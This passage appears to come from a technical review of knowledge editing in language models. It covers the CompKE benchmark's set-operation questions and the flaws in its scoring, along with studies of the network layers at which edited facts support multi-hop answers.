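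Removing an earlier edit is easier. *OneEdit* (Zhang, Xi and colleagues, 2024) saves the weight change from each edit. When a newer fact contradicts an edited one, the system subtracts the old change before making the new one, so that the old edit doesn't interfere. The subtraction may work less well if other edits came in between, because those were calculated for a model that still contained the old change. The system also can't delete a fact that the model learned in training, because there is no saved change to subtract.

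When a relation has several correct answers, an edit can remove one from the model's output without deleting it from the model. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) found that the original facts remain encoded after ROME edits, and that a mask trained on a few edits could recover the original facts behind other edits. If an edit removed John from the output by promoting Smith and Dave, a mask might recover his name in the same way.

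Methods designed to erase knowledge can have a related problem, in which later erasures partly undo earlier ones. *Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (2026) erased a fact about the Eiffel Tower from Qwen2 0.5B and then erased two unrelated concepts. The model's loss on the Eiffel Tower fact, which is higher the less likely the model finds it, rose from 0.05 to 8.91 with the first erasure, then fell to 5.21 and 4.85 as the other concepts were erased. If the loss is read as the probability of a single word, that probability dropped from 95 percent to about 1 in 7,400, then recovered to about 1 in 130, which is still far from its original level. The paper therefore recommends rechecking a deletion after every later edit.

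## Questions that combine lists of answers

After a set edit, a model may give the new list correctly but still fail a question that requires it to intersect that list with another, merge the two, or filter the list by a condition. CompKE, the benchmark that Cheng and colleagues built around set edits, tests this with 11,924 questions. Every editing method they tried scored low on it, but the results are hard to interpret because a flaw in the scoring means that an unedited model could, in principle, outscore all of them.

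### Questions as graphs

Cheng and colleagues describe a question as a graph $Q = (\mathbf{S}, \mathbf{L})$, where $\mathbf{S}$ is a collection of entity sets and $\mathbf{L}$ is a collection of links from one set to another. There are four kinds of link. In the formulas, $D$ is the collection of all facts, and $A_r(s)$ is the set of objects that $D$ lists for subject $s$ and relation $r$.

| Link | What it does | Formula |
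|---|---|---|
| Mapping | Follows a relation from every member of a set and pools the results | $S_j = \bigcup_{s \in S_i} A_r(s)$ |
| Condition | Keeps the members that have relation $r$ to a given entity $s'$ | $S_j = \{s \in S_i : (s, r, s') \in D\}$ |
| Intersection | Keeps what all the sets have in common | $S_j = \bigcap_k S_k$ |
| Union | Keeps whatever is in at least one of the sets | $S_j = \bigcup_k S_k$ |

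The multi-hop questions in MQuAKE are a special case, in which every link is a mapping and every set has one member.

The question about where *Christine* and *Pacific Heights* were both filmed uses two mappings and an intersection:

| Set | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Locations of *Christine* | Los Angeles | San Francisco, Los Angeles, New York |
| Locations of *Pacific Heights* | San Francisco, Los Angeles | San Francisco, Los Angeles |
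| Intersection (the answer) | Los Angeles | San Francisco, Los Angeles |

Other questions mix these operations with chains. One asks for the nationality of a person who is both a sibling of Mona Simpson and a founder of Apple. The bridge entity, Steve Jobs, is the result of an intersection. Another asks which language spoken in Palau is also the official language of the country where Ball State University is, so a two-hop chain produces one of the two lists. A union question asks which awards either the film *Gladiator* or Branko Lustig, one of its producers, has been nominated for.

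### Building the dataset

Cheng and colleagues made the questions in six steps:

1. They chose relations from Wikidata, combining one-to-many relations such as a film's cast with one-to-one relations such as a country's capital. The paper's text gives the number of relations as 37, but its appendix lists 40.
2. They sampled well-known facts and dropped those that GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct could not recall.
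3. They wrote sample questions by hand, removed the names to get templates, and filled the templates with the sampled facts. They discarded questions that had no answer, produced an empty set along the way, or combined incompatible types of entity.
4. They picked mappings at random and replaced their lists of objects with invented ones.
5. When several edits gave the same subject and relation different new lists, they kept one at random.
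6. They had GPT-4o-mini write three wordings of each question, using eight hand-made examples for each template.

About 81 percent of the questions involve a single edit, and the rest involve two to five. Nearly half of all the questions (5,770) take three steps, like the film question, while 2,949 take four and 2,581 take five. Just five relations (cast member, gender, citizenship, place of education and film director) make up 58 percent of the total in the paper's chart of relation frequencies.

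The second step favours some of the tested models over others. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored highest in the study, can probably recall the facts that the closely related GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct can recall. A model with three billion parameters may never have learned some of these facts, and would then fail for reasons unrelated to editing.

The fifth step probably leaves some conflicts. Zhong and colleagues applied a similar check to MQuAKE's 3,000-instance sample, but auditors still found conflicts in a third of it. In CompKE, another question's edit to the locations of *Pacific Heights* would pass the check, but it would change the correct answer to the film question whenever both edits were applied.

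Some of the questions are odd, such as one that asks which of Nikolaus Joseph von Jacquin's doctoral students did not major in computer science. Jacquin was an eighteenth-century botanist, so the condition excludes none of his students before any edit.

### Two scores and their average

Let $A$ be the correct set of answers before the edit, $A'$ the correct set after it, and $M'(q)$ the edited model's answer to question $q$. Cheng and colleagues define two sets,

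$$A_{aug} = A' \setminus A, \qquad A_{ret} = A' \cap A$$

which contain the answers that the edit adds and those that it leaves in place. Augment accuracy (Aug) and retain accuracy (Ret) are the average shares of these two sets that the model names:

$$\text{Aug} = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\frac{|M'(q) \cap A_{aug}|}{|A_{aug}|}\right], \qquad \text{Ret} = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\frac{|M'(q) \cap A_{ret}|}{|A_{ret}|}\right]$$

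Overall accuracy (Acc) is the average of the two. In the film example, $A_{aug}$ contains San Francisco and $A_{ret}$ contains Los Angeles. A model that answers only "San Francisco" gets 1 for Aug, 0 for Ret and 0.5 for Acc.

These sets describe the final answer, not the edited list. The edit adds New York to the list of *Christine*'s locations, but New York is not in $A_{aug}$ because it is not part of the correct answer.

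### Results on five models

Cheng and colleagues tested ROME and MEMIT along with two memory-based methods, MeLLo and PokeMQA, which split a question into smaller ones and look up the relevant edits. They used three open instruction-tuned models and two OpenAI models, all from 2024 or earlier. ROME and MEMIT cannot edit the OpenAI models because OpenAI does not release their weights. All scores are percentages.

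| Model | Method | Aug, 1 edit | Ret, 1 edit | Acc, 1 edit | Acc, 100 edits | Acc, 3,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | ROME | 12.61 | 17.91 | 15.26 | 4.60 | 1.21 |
| | MEMIT | 20.99 | 23.86 | 22.43 | 7.27 | 2.64 |
| | MeLLo | 5.40 | 2.25 | 3.83 | 3.23 | 1.35 |
| | PokeMQA | 4.26 | 1.85 | 3.06 | 2.12 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | ROME | 22.82 | 25.09 | 23.96 | 7.74 | 0.86 |
| | MEMIT | 29.40 | 27.72 | 28.56 | 24.46 | 1.97 |
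| | MeLLo | 17.78 | 13.38 | 15.58 | 13.84 | 10.79 |
| | PokeMQA | 15.59 | 11.41 | 13.50 | 10.92 | 7.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ROME | 7.44 | 24.84 | 16.14 | 1.32 | 0.59 |
| | MEMIT | 4.90 | 33.22 | 19.06 | 17.14 | 17.12 |
| | MeLLo | 14.06 | 17.95 | 16.00 | 13.51 | 11.58 |
| | PokeMQA | 11.40 | 15.10 | 13.25 | 12.86 | 10.09 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | MeLLo | 49.21 | 44.88 | 47.05 | 40.60 | 35.60 |
| | PokeMQA | 23.20 | 25.15 | 24.18 | 22.38 | 21.20 |
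| GPT-4o-mini | MeLLo | 22.07 | 25.19 | 23.63 | 21.96 | 20.45 |
| | PokeMQA | 36.60 | 42.33 | 39.47 | 38.39 | 31.69 |

With one edit, MEMIT scored highest on all three open models. The memory-based methods did worst on the smallest model. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited ability to follow multi-step instructions.

Cheng and colleagues report two different scores for MeLLo with GPT-4o-mini. Their abstract gives 39.47, but their results table gives 23.63 and lists 39.47 for PokeMQA. The published conference version has the same discrepancy. The two rows may have been swapped in the table, since MeLLo beat PokeMQA on each of the other four models. MeLLo also did better with GPT-4o-mini on another dataset, MQuAKE-CF, where *Mitigating Error Accumulation in Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering* (Guo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports 43.2 percent for MeLLo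 and 35.3 percent for PokeMQA. These results suggest a swap but don't settle which figure is right for CompKE.

Cheng and colleagues don't report how often an edited model gives the new list when asked for it directly, so a low score could mean either that the edit failed or that the model couldn't use the new list. They also don't specify whether ROME and MEMIT were given each new list as one string or object by object. That choice changed MEMIT's recall by about 15 points in Wei and colleagues' experiments.

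### Collapse with many edits

ROME and MEMIT usually failed almost completely when they made many edits. On Qwen2.5 7B, MEMIT's accuracy was 28.56 percent with one edit, 24.46 percent with 100 and 1.97 percent with 3,000. ROME's had fallen to 7.74 percent by 100 edits. MeLLo and PokeMQA declined more slowly on this model because they don't change its weights, and at 3,000 edits both were much more accurate than ROME and MEMIT.

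These failures are not specific to questions about lists. Cheng and colleagues asked a small model edited with MEMIT which award nominations Christian Bale shares with the film *In America*. After one edit, the model replied in a normal sentence that both had Golden Globe nominations. After 100 edits, it produced a jumble of word fragments, with a few readable sentences about something else. After 1,000, the output was mostly a few Chinese characters and pieces of English words, repeated. A model in this state would fail any test, so the scores at 3,000 edits are little evidence of whether the model could intersect two lists.

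ROME might also have performed better with different settings. The listed settings turn off its adjustment for statistics from ordinary text, which in ROME's standard code removes the protective multiplication by $C^{-1}$.

MEMIT on Llama 3.1 8B is an exception. Its accuracy fell only slightly, from 19.06 percent with one edit to 17.12 percent with 3,000. Its two component scores were far apart. With one edit, the model named 33.22 percent of the retained answers but only 4.90 percent of the added ones. With 3,000 edits, it named 29.20 and 5.03 percent, respectively.

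One explanation is that the edits hardly changed this model. It would then keep giving old answers, some of which are still correct, and would not collapse. Without a direct test of the edited facts, this remains a guess. If it is right, the cause is probably something in this setup, because Dong and colleagues achieved 99.8 percent recall with MEMIT on the similar Llama 3 8B. Yet MEMIT had the highest accuracy of the four methods on Llama 3.1 8B at all three batch sizes in the table.

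### Repeating the new list

Cheng and colleagues were surprised that MEMIT did so much better than MeLLo on Qwen2.5 3B. They looked at individual answers and concluded that MEMIT's score was largely due to overfitting. The edited model repeated the inserted objects whether or not they fitted the question.

Their example asks which educational institutions both Ted Schroeder, a tennis player, and Laurene Powell Jobs attended. An edit replaces Schroeder's schools.

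| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Ted Schroeder | Stanford University, Glendale High School | The Wharton School, University of Cambridge |
| Laurene Powell Jobs | University of Pennsylvania, Stanford University, The Wharton School | The same three |
| Correct answer | Stanford University | The Wharton School |

After a MEMIT edit, Qwen2.5 3B answered "The Wharton School, University of Cambridge". This is Schroeder's new list, with no sign that the model compared it with Powell Jobs's schools. The answer still gets full marks for Aug, because it includes the only added answer, Wharton. Cambridge is wrong, but including it lowers neither score.

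*The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) uses the term *surface compliance* for a related problem, in which editors score well because the model mimics the target output while its underlying beliefs stay the same.

The Schroeder case is not a rare accident of the data. Suppose an edit changes a list from $O$ to $O'$ and the question intersects it with another list, $B$. The correct answer is then

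$$A' = O' \cap B$$

Everything in this set is also in $O'$. A model that ignores $B$ and lists everything in $O'$ therefore names every correct answer and gets the highest possible score on both Aug and Ret. In the film example, it would answer "San Francisco, Los Angeles, New York" and score 100 percent. The same holds when the question asks only for items in the edited list that meet a condition.

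For a union, the added answers are

$$A_{aug} = O' \setminus (O \cup B)$$

and these are all in $O'$ as well. Reciting the new list again guarantees full marks for Aug, although Ret drops if the model leaves out answers that appear only in $B$.

But overfitting can't fully explain MEMIT's results. If its edited models output the new list every time, they would get the maximum Aug score on every question that uses the edited list directly in an intersection, a union or a filter. MEMIT's Aug was 20.99 percent on Qwen2.5 3B and no higher than 29.40 percent on any model. Either the models output the complete list only some of the time, or a large share of the questions have a different structure. Cheng and colleagues print one example and do not report how many answers fit the pattern.

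### What an unedited model would score

The results table has no row for unedited models, but the definitions determine the scores of a perfectly informed one, which would answer every question with $A$, the old correct set. Its Aug would be 0, because $A_{aug}$ excludes everything in $A$, and its Ret would be 100 percent, because $A_{ret}$ is part of $A$. Its Acc would therefore be 50 percent. In the film example, this model would answer "Los Angeles" and score 50 percent, even though its answer does not reflect the edit.

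A model that knew all the old facts and had learned none of the new ones would score higher than the best result in the table, 47.05 percent.

No real model knows that much, and the tested ones would have scored below 50 percent before editing, though how far below is unknown. Without that baseline, a score of 19 percent could mean that the edit taught the model something, changed nothing, or destroyed half of what the model knew.

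On some questions, a model can even get a perfect score by giving the old answer. The paper introduces CompKE with the question of which Italian was a crew member on both *Life Is Beautiful* and *The Legend of 1900*. In the example's data, the two crews share Giuseppe and Ennio, both Italian. An edit then makes Ennio American, which leaves Giuseppe as the only correct answer. An unedited model would still answer "Giuseppe and Ennio". Its Ret would be perfect because it names Giuseppe, and Aug does not apply because the edit adds no answers, so neither score penalises the model for including Ennio.

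This example also shows a gap in the definitions. If an edit adds no answers, Aug becomes 0 divided by 0. The same happens to Ret in the Schroeder case, where no old answer remains correct. Cheng and colleagues don't explain how they handled such questions. If they skipped these questions, Aug and Ret are averages over different sets of questions. If they counted the undefined scores as zeros, even a perfect model would score below 100 percent.

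The scoring flaws also undermine a comparison with MQuAKE. Cheng and colleagues concluded that CompKE is harder than the MQuAKE datasets because MeLLo and PokeMQA, both run on GPT-4o-mini, scored lower on it. They may be right, but the two benchmarks are scored differently. CompKE lacks MQuAKE's generous rule about the three wordings, but it gives partial credit for incomplete lists and can reward old answers.

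### List questions without any edit

Research on unedited models suggests that the missing baseline would be low. In *KnowledgeBerg*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested 11 open models on two tasks. The first was to write out 1,183 complete lists, such as the 88 officially recognised constellations. The second was to answer 4,800 multiple-choice questions that require operations on such lists, like filtering, counting or taking a union.

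On the first task, the models scored between 5.26 and 36.88 on F1, which combines the share of the model's items that are correct with the share of the correct items it names. On the second, they answered 16.00 to 44.19 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 10 to 12.5 percent for guessing. CompKE's examples involve only a few names, while KnowledgeBerg's lists average 18 items, so their scores are not directly comparable.

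Models that were good at listing answers were not necessarily good at reasoning about the lists. Mistral Small 24B had one of the highest F1 scores for listing, 33.26, but answered only 19.88 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly. Qwen3.5 27B had an F1 of 12.16 and the best multiple-choice accuracy, 44.19 percent. Across individual questions, the correlation between F1 and accuracy was almost zero.

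Zhang and colleagues distinguish three possible causes of failure: the model lacks some of the items, it doesn't recognise that the question calls for a complete list, or it makes a mistake in the operation. Each of these could also make an edited model fail on CompKE. A better edit could repair only the first, and only for the list that the edit changes.

Language models can get set operations wrong even when they need no knowledge of the world. In one analysis in *SetLexSem Challenge* (2024), where a model had to combine sets of numbers or words, it got about 98 percent of unions right but only 66 percent of intersections of numbers. A model that answers the film question directly has to recall the lists and also intersect them, which is the harder operation. Cheng and colleagues do not separate their scores by operation, so it isn't clear whether edited models also do worse on intersections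 than on unions.

### Measures that would separate the failures

Three further measures would expose most of these errors. Precision is the share of the model's answers that are correct:

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{|M'(q) \cap A'|}{|M'(q)|}$$

Deletion rate is the share of outdated answers that the model leaves out. With $A_{del} = A \setminus A'$, it is

$$\text{Deletion rate} = \frac{|A_{del} \setminus M'(q)|}{|A_{del}|}$$

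Exact set match requires $M'(q) = A'$, with no missing or extra answers. The table applies all five measures to possible answers to the three example questions. A dash means the measure is undefined.

| Question and model's answer | Aug | Ret | Precision | Deletion rate | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Films:** Los Angeles | 0 | 1 | 1 | – | No |
| San Francisco, Los Angeles, New York | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | – | No |
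| San Francisco, Los Angeles | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | Yes |
| **Schools:** Stanford | 0 | – | 0 | 0 | No |
| Wharton, Cambridge | 1 | – | 1/2 | 1 | No |
| Wharton, Stanford | 1 | – | 1/2 | 0 | No |
| Wharton | 1 | – | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| **Italian crew:** Giuseppe, Ennio | – | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | No |

"Wharton, Cambridge" and "Wharton, Stanford" have the same precision, but the first includes an item from the new list that doesn't belong in the answer, while the second keeps an old answer that the edit should have removed. Only the deletion rate distinguishes them. On its own, though, the deletion rate is easy to score well on, because a model that gives no useful answer also leaves out every old one.

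Exact match catches every error in the table, including the film answer that does not reflect the edit. But it gives no credit to a model that omits one name out of twenty. Reporting it alongside precision and the existing scores would show how far off a wrong answer is.

None of these measures is new. *Language Modeling with Editable External Knowledge* (2024) used exact set match for questions such as "List all siblings of Liam". *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) scores complete lists by precision, recall and F1, and separately asks the model a yes-or-no question about each candidate. A yes-or-no test for CompKE could ask whether both films were shot in San Francisco, and then whether both were shot in New York. This would help distinguish a model that has the right facts but writes an incomplete list from one that lacks them.

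Stricter scoring would also need clearer questions. "Where were the movies Christine and Pacific Heights filmed?" can be read as asking for every place where either movie was filmed. On that reading, a model that recited the edited list would be correct, so scoring precision would penalise a reasonable reply. This kind of ambiguity is well known, and *MARCH* (2025), a benchmark of ambiguous multi-hop questions, includes the scope of "and" and "or" among its 18 syntactic ambiguities. The Schroeder question avoids the problem because it asks which institutions "both" people attended.

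A simple check would be to ask for the intersection and the union of the same two lists, using "both" in one question and "either" in the other. After the film edit, the two answers should differ by New York. A model that gives the same three cities each time is not performing the operation, even though it would get full marks on both questions under CompKE's scoring.

It is also unclear whether newer editing methods handle lists better. Guo and colleagues tested their method on MQuAKE-CF and on DUNE, a benchmark of edits written in ordinary language, but not on CompKE. *DynEdit* (2026), which makes many edits in sequence, was tested on four benchmarks, including MQuAKE but not CompKE.

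## Where in the network an edited fact is available

An edited model can store a new fact and still be unable to use it to answer a compound question, because the layer that supplies the fact has already run by the time the model needs it. To answer a two-hop question, the model must use the first fact in its lower layers and the second in higher ones, but ROME writes each fact into a single layer and MEMIT into a few neighbouring ones. Researchers have tested this explanation by moving edits to other layers and by designing repairs that should work if it is right.

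### How a model answers two hops in one pass

*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) studied how unedited models complete sentences such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. The researchers built 82,020 such questions from Wikidata and removed those that a model could answer by a shortcut, for example by completing "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono".

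To see when the bridge entity appears, researchers copied the running vector from one token at one layer into a second prompt that makes the model name and describe an entity. For a question about "Imagine" whose bridge entity is John Lennon, the vector contained information about him if the model then described him. Across six models, this worked for 41 to 78 percent of the questions at the last token of the first hop ("Imagine" in this example), almost always with vectors from the lower layers. The final answer became readable in higher layers, at the last token of the sentence. Information about the bridge entity passed between these two tokens mostly in the middle layers.

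In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the bridge entity first became readable at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered the whole question correctly, and at layer 11.9 when it could recall both facts but failed the question. Biran and colleagues call this failure "hopping too late" because the bridge entity appears only after the layers that could look up a fact about it have run. In two of the six models, however, the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier in the failures than in the successes.

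Back-patching tests this more directly. The researchers ran a question the model had failed, saved the running vector at one token in a higher layer, and ran the question again with that vector inserted at the same token in a lower layer. The lower layers could then process information that had arrived too late in the first run. This corrected the answers to 32 to 66 percent of the failed questions, depending on the model and the token.

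These rates are upper limits, because Biran and colleagues counted a question as rescued if any pair of layers worked. A model with 32 layers has 496 pairs, so some rescues may be due to chance. They do not offer back-patching as a practical method, since a user would not know in advance which pair to choose.

*CaKE* provides evidence that the later layers use the bridge entity. For example, in a sentence asking for the currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, it replaces the representation of the bridge entity, France, at the last token with that of China. If the model uses this representation, its answer should change to the renminbi. Answers changed as predicted in 85 percent of cases for Llama 3 8B Instruct and 97 percent for Qwen2.5 7B Instruct.

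The same paper found that lateness is only one cause of failure. When Llama 3 failed every question that used a given bridge entity and second relation, the entity was readable at the last token only 18 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for correct answers. In these cases, copying the entity there from the first-hop token usually helped most. In other failures, the entity reached the last token, but apparently too weakly, and back-patching helped more.

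### Why the same edit works as a first hop but not as a second

Suppose ROME edits layer 5 to make Rishi Sunak the head of government of the United Kingdom. The question "Who is married to the Prime Minister of the United Kingdom?" names the edited subject, the United Kingdom. At the last token of that name, the model computes the subject key, layer 5 returns the new value, and all the layers above can use it to find Akshata Murty.

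If a question asks who leads the government of the country where Big Ben stands, the edited subject, the United Kingdom, is a bridge entity that the question does not name. The model has not yet identified the country when layer 5 runs, so it does not compute the subject key there. It identifies the country only after layer 5, and the unedited layers above may still supply Boris Johnson.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, tested this prediction on GPT-J with about 300 questions of each kind. They edited layers 3 to 8 with PMET, a method closely related to MEMIT.

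| | Edited fact is the first hop | Edited fact is the second hop |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model, original answers | 50.6% | 41.7% |
| After the edit, new answers | 64.3% | 2.9% |

In the unedited model, information about the bridge entity peaked in layers 15 to 17 at the last token of a two-hop question, and information about the answer peaked there in layers 21 to 24. Weakening the bridge entity's signal in layers 17 to 19 made the answer less likely. PMET's edits were all in much earlier layers.

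A method that writes facts near the top of the network should have the opposite weakness. WISE stores new facts in extra weights at a late layer and switches to them when it recognises a relevant question. *CaKE* compared it with ROME:

| Model | Method | Edited fact is the first hop | Edited fact is the second hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | ROME (early layer) | 16.7% | 7.8% |
| | WISE (late layer) | 49.9% | 67.4% |
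| Qwen2.5 7B | ROME (early layer) | 10.6% | 8.3% |
| | WISE (late layer) | 8.3% | 33.6% |

Each method did better on the kind of question its depth should favour. But the difference for ROME on Qwen2.5 is small and both scores are low, so depth cannot be the only problem there.

### Moving a ROME edit up the network

WISE and ROME differ in more than the depth of their edits. To isolate the effect of depth, He and colleagues used only ROME and varied only the edited layer. They edited GPT-J, which has 28 layers, and tested it on 240 two-hop questions whose first fact had changed and 359 whose second fact had changed. They included example questions in the prompt to encourage the model to answer without writing out steps.

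The "single fact" columns show how often the model gave the new object when asked a reworded question about the edited fact alone.

| Layers edited | First hop edited: single fact | First hop edited: two-hop question | Second hop edited: single fact | Second hop edited: two-hop question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5% | 28.3% | 79.7% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 89.6% | 22.5% | 72.1% | 6.7% |
| 15 | 72.5% | 14.2% | 52.6% | 8.9% |
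| 20 | 31.7% | 3.3% | 28.1% | 10.0% |
| 5 and 20 | 95.4% | 27.5% | 60.7% | 6.4% |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 97.5% | 23.3% | 91.6% | 39.8% |

As the edit moves from layer 5 to layer 20, accuracy falls from 28.3 to 3.3 percent when the edited fact is the first hop and rises from 3.9 to 10.0 percent when it is the second. The diagnosis predicts this pattern, but the rise is small.

An edit made in a late layer carries over less to a reworded question, even one with a single hop, because the subject keys for the two wordings are less similar there. He et al. found that the average cosine similarity between these keys fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to 0.50 at layer 25.

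Dividing each two-hop score by the single-fact score next to it roughly corrects for the loss of generality. From layer 5 to layer 20, the ratio falls from 31 to 10 percent for first-hop edits and rises from 5 to 36 percent for second-hop edits. Editing at a deeper layer therefore seems to help second hops considerably, but the loss of generality hides most of the benefit in the raw scores.

### Copying the edit into six layers

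An editor usually can't know whether a later question will use a fact as its first hop or its second. To address this, He and colleagues use redundant editing, which puts the same fact at several depths in the network. They run ROME separately on each chosen layer of the original model, then load all the edited matrices into one model.

With six copies, accuracy averaged over the two sets of questions rose from 16.1 percent (layer 5 alone) to 31.6 percent. Accuracy rose from 3.9 to 39.8 percent for second-hop edits but fell by 5 points for first-hop edits.

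Editing both an early layer and a late one, layers 5 and 20, gave only 6.4 percent on second-hop edits, less than editing layer 20 alone. This suggests that depth is not the whole problem. He and colleagues attribute the result to edits at layer 20 generalising poorly, and argue that more copies raise the chance that one is both high enough to be useful and low enough to generalise.

Another possible explanation is that six copies together promote the new object much more strongly than a single edit would, because ROME calculates each copy as if it were the only one. Putting six copies in neighbouring early layers would help distinguish the two explanations, but the published comparison doesn't include this setting.

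The side effects make the second explanation hard to dismiss. On CounterFact's neighbour test, which He and colleagues call specificity, the score fell from 76.3 percent with one edit to 17.0 percent with six. With six edits, GPT-J preferred the inserted object in 83 percent of the questions about neighbouring subjects, where that object was wrong. The inserted object is always the right answer to the second-hop questions, so a model that gave it almost indiscriminately would do well on them. He and colleagues' measurements of overfitting lend some support to this explanation.

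A milder version of the repair, with one copy in each of layers 5, 10 and 20, did less damage. It raised average two-hop accuracy to 20.2 percent and lowered the neighbour score to 50.8 percent. The six-copy model also produced text that was much more repetitive.

### IFMET: a second edit in deeper layers

Zhang and colleagues' method, IFMET, also writes each fact twice, but it calculates the second edit for the situation in which the model will need it. Suppose the edit changes the capital of Spain from Madrid to Hartford. The procedure has two stages:

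1. IFMET uses PMET to edit layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J at the last token of "Spain", with the ordinary prompt "The capital of Spain is".
2. It looks up a fact that leads to Spain, such as Barcelona's country, and builds the prompt "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is". It then edits layers 16 to 20 at the last token of this prompt, so that the model answers "Hartford".

The second stage therefore differs from the first in prompt, token and depth. On MQuAKE's 3,000-instance sample, multi-hop accuracy without written reasoning was 23.0 percent with IFMET, compared with 11.2 percent with PMET. The gain was largest when the edits were at the end of the chain, where accuracy rose from 6.5 to 33.4 percent and the share of old answers fell from 41.9 to 24.3 percent.

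Accuracy also rose from 12.1 to 20.2 percent for edits at the start of the chain, where an early edit should already be enough. This is less surprising given that the category includes chains with several edits in a row, in which the second edited subject is an unnamed bridge entity.

Zhang and colleagues then tested the method on a subset of the data with parts removed or changed. They measured recall by CounterFact's standard, which only requires the model to give the new object a higher probability than the old one.

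| Version | Multi-hop accuracy | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| PMET (first stage only) | 15.9% | 88.2% |
| IFMET (both stages) | 28.4% | 99.6% |
| Second stage only | 23.1% | 66.6% |
| Second stage with the ordinary prompt | 17.7% | 100.0% |
| Second stage in early layers | 15.1% | 99.6% |

The last row is the best evidence for the diagnosis, because neither the two-hop prompt nor the deeper edit explains the gain alone. The two-hop prompt did not help when IFMET applied it to early layers, and editing the deep layers with the ordinary prompt added less than 2 points. The neighbour score fell from 78.6 to 69.9 percent, a far smaller loss than with six ROME copies, so the gain is less likely here to come from the model repeating the new object indiscriminately.

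IFMET gets some help because its second-stage prompts resemble the test questions. It takes the leading facts from Wikidata and uses only the kinds of relation that occur in MQuAKE. In describing this step, Zhang and colleagues do not mention excluding facts that the test questions use. Most of the gain over PMET remained without Wikidata. When the leading facts came from Llama 2 7B instead, multi-hop accuracy was 26.9 percent, compared with 28.4 percent using Wikidata and 16.4 percent for PMET.

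Researchers are still studying exactly what such deep edits change. *ACE* (2025) describes the process at the level of single neurons: an unnamed bridge entity activates "query" neurons, which activate the "value" neurons needed for the next hop. According to *ACE*, earlier editing methods do not account for either type of neuron.

### CaKE: practice questions that use the fact

CaKE fine-tunes all layers and leaves the choice among them to training. It uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. For each edit, another language model writes practice questions based on templates.

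Suppose the new fact is that a certain person is a citizen of Japan. In one kind of practice question, this person wears green, two others wear red and blue, and the model must give the citizenship of the person in green. It must first work out who that is, so the new fact is the second hop. In another kind, a book discusses Japan on page 6 and China on page 72, and the model must name the page that covers the person's country. Here the new fact is the first hop. Because the clothes and page numbers are invented, the practice questions do not reveal the real-world facts that the test questions need.

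On the corrected MQuAKE subset, CaKE scored far higher than the methods it was compared with in the original paper:

| Method | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA on the plain facts | 24.6% | 25.9% |
| IFMET (reimplemented) | 36.5% | 24.5% |
| CaKE | 57.1% | 63.1% |

CaKE's practice questions have two hops, but accuracy also improved on chains of three and four. Scores on general benchmarks barely changed. Plain LoRA did much better on Llama 3 70B than on smaller models, though it still scored below CaKE (50.2 percent versus 63.3), so a larger model seems to need less of this practice.

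CaKE is a weaker test of the depth explanation than IFMET because it changes the training text and lets every layer adapt. Its advantage could come from better use of the network or from more varied text about the new fact.

For a closer comparison, Shi gave ordinary LoRA fine-tuning six paraphrases of each fact. CaKE's lead on two-hop questions then shrank to between 4 and 7 points on three models. It disappeared on the 213 questions in which the new object is the bridge entity, where CaKE answered 27 to 34 percent correctly, about the same as ordinary fine-tuning. The practice questions do not seem to make a new fact more useful as a first hop.

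### What the later layers need from the bridge

According to Shi, fine-tuning teaches the model to output the new object but doesn't put a representation of it where the second hop can use it. If an edit changes a person's citizenship to Japan, the running vector at "the country of citizenship of" that person should then resemble the vector the model computes when it reads the word "Japan". After fine-tuning or CaKE, it mostly does not. At layer 24 of Qwen2.5 7B, the vector was closer to the new entity's vector than to the old one's in only 38 percent of questions after fine-tuning and 37 percent after CaKE, compared with 23 percent before the edit.

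Shi then replaced this vector with the unedited model's vector for the new entity and changed nothing else. This raised the accuracy of the fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models from 21–28 percent to about 55 percent. Inserting the vector for the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20 percent. The edited models could therefore perform the second hop when they had the right input.

In a separate test on the unedited Qwen2.5, inserting a bridge entity helped in layers 2 to 10 but not in late layers. Yet the model continued to use the bridge entity until about layer 24 of 28, so the correct representation has to appear early and remain available.

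Shi's own method, LEGIBLE, trains for this directly. It adds a term to ordinary fine-tuning:

$$\mathcal{L}_{read} = \frac{\|h_t(d(s)) - e_t(o^*)\|^2}{\|e_t(o^*)\|^2}$$

Here $d(s)$ is a phrase that describes the bridge, such as "the country of citizenship of" followed by the edited subject, and $h_t$ is the edited model's vector in layer $t$ at the end of that phrase. The target, $e_t(o^*)$, is the unedited model's vector for the new object in the neutral sentence "This is about" followed by the object's name. Another term keeps the vectors for other subjects of the same relation unchanged.

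| Questions in which the new object is the bridge | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model, original facts | 54% | 51% | 52% |
| Fine-tuning | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| CaKE | 27% | 34% | 31% |
| LEGIBLE | 71% | 62% | 63% |

LEGIBLE's training text includes short descriptions of the bridge but no multi-hop questions. The model generates these descriptions itself, and they can resemble the wording of a test question. This resemblance does not explain the result, because LEGIBLE did equally well on the three quarters of questions whose description was not in its training text.

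ROME-style edits enter the network early, at the subject's name, so they reach the layers that need the first hop. AlphaEdit, which works this way, answered about half of these questions, far more than fine-tuning or CaKE. To work as a first hop, an edit must enter early enough and take a form that later layers can use.

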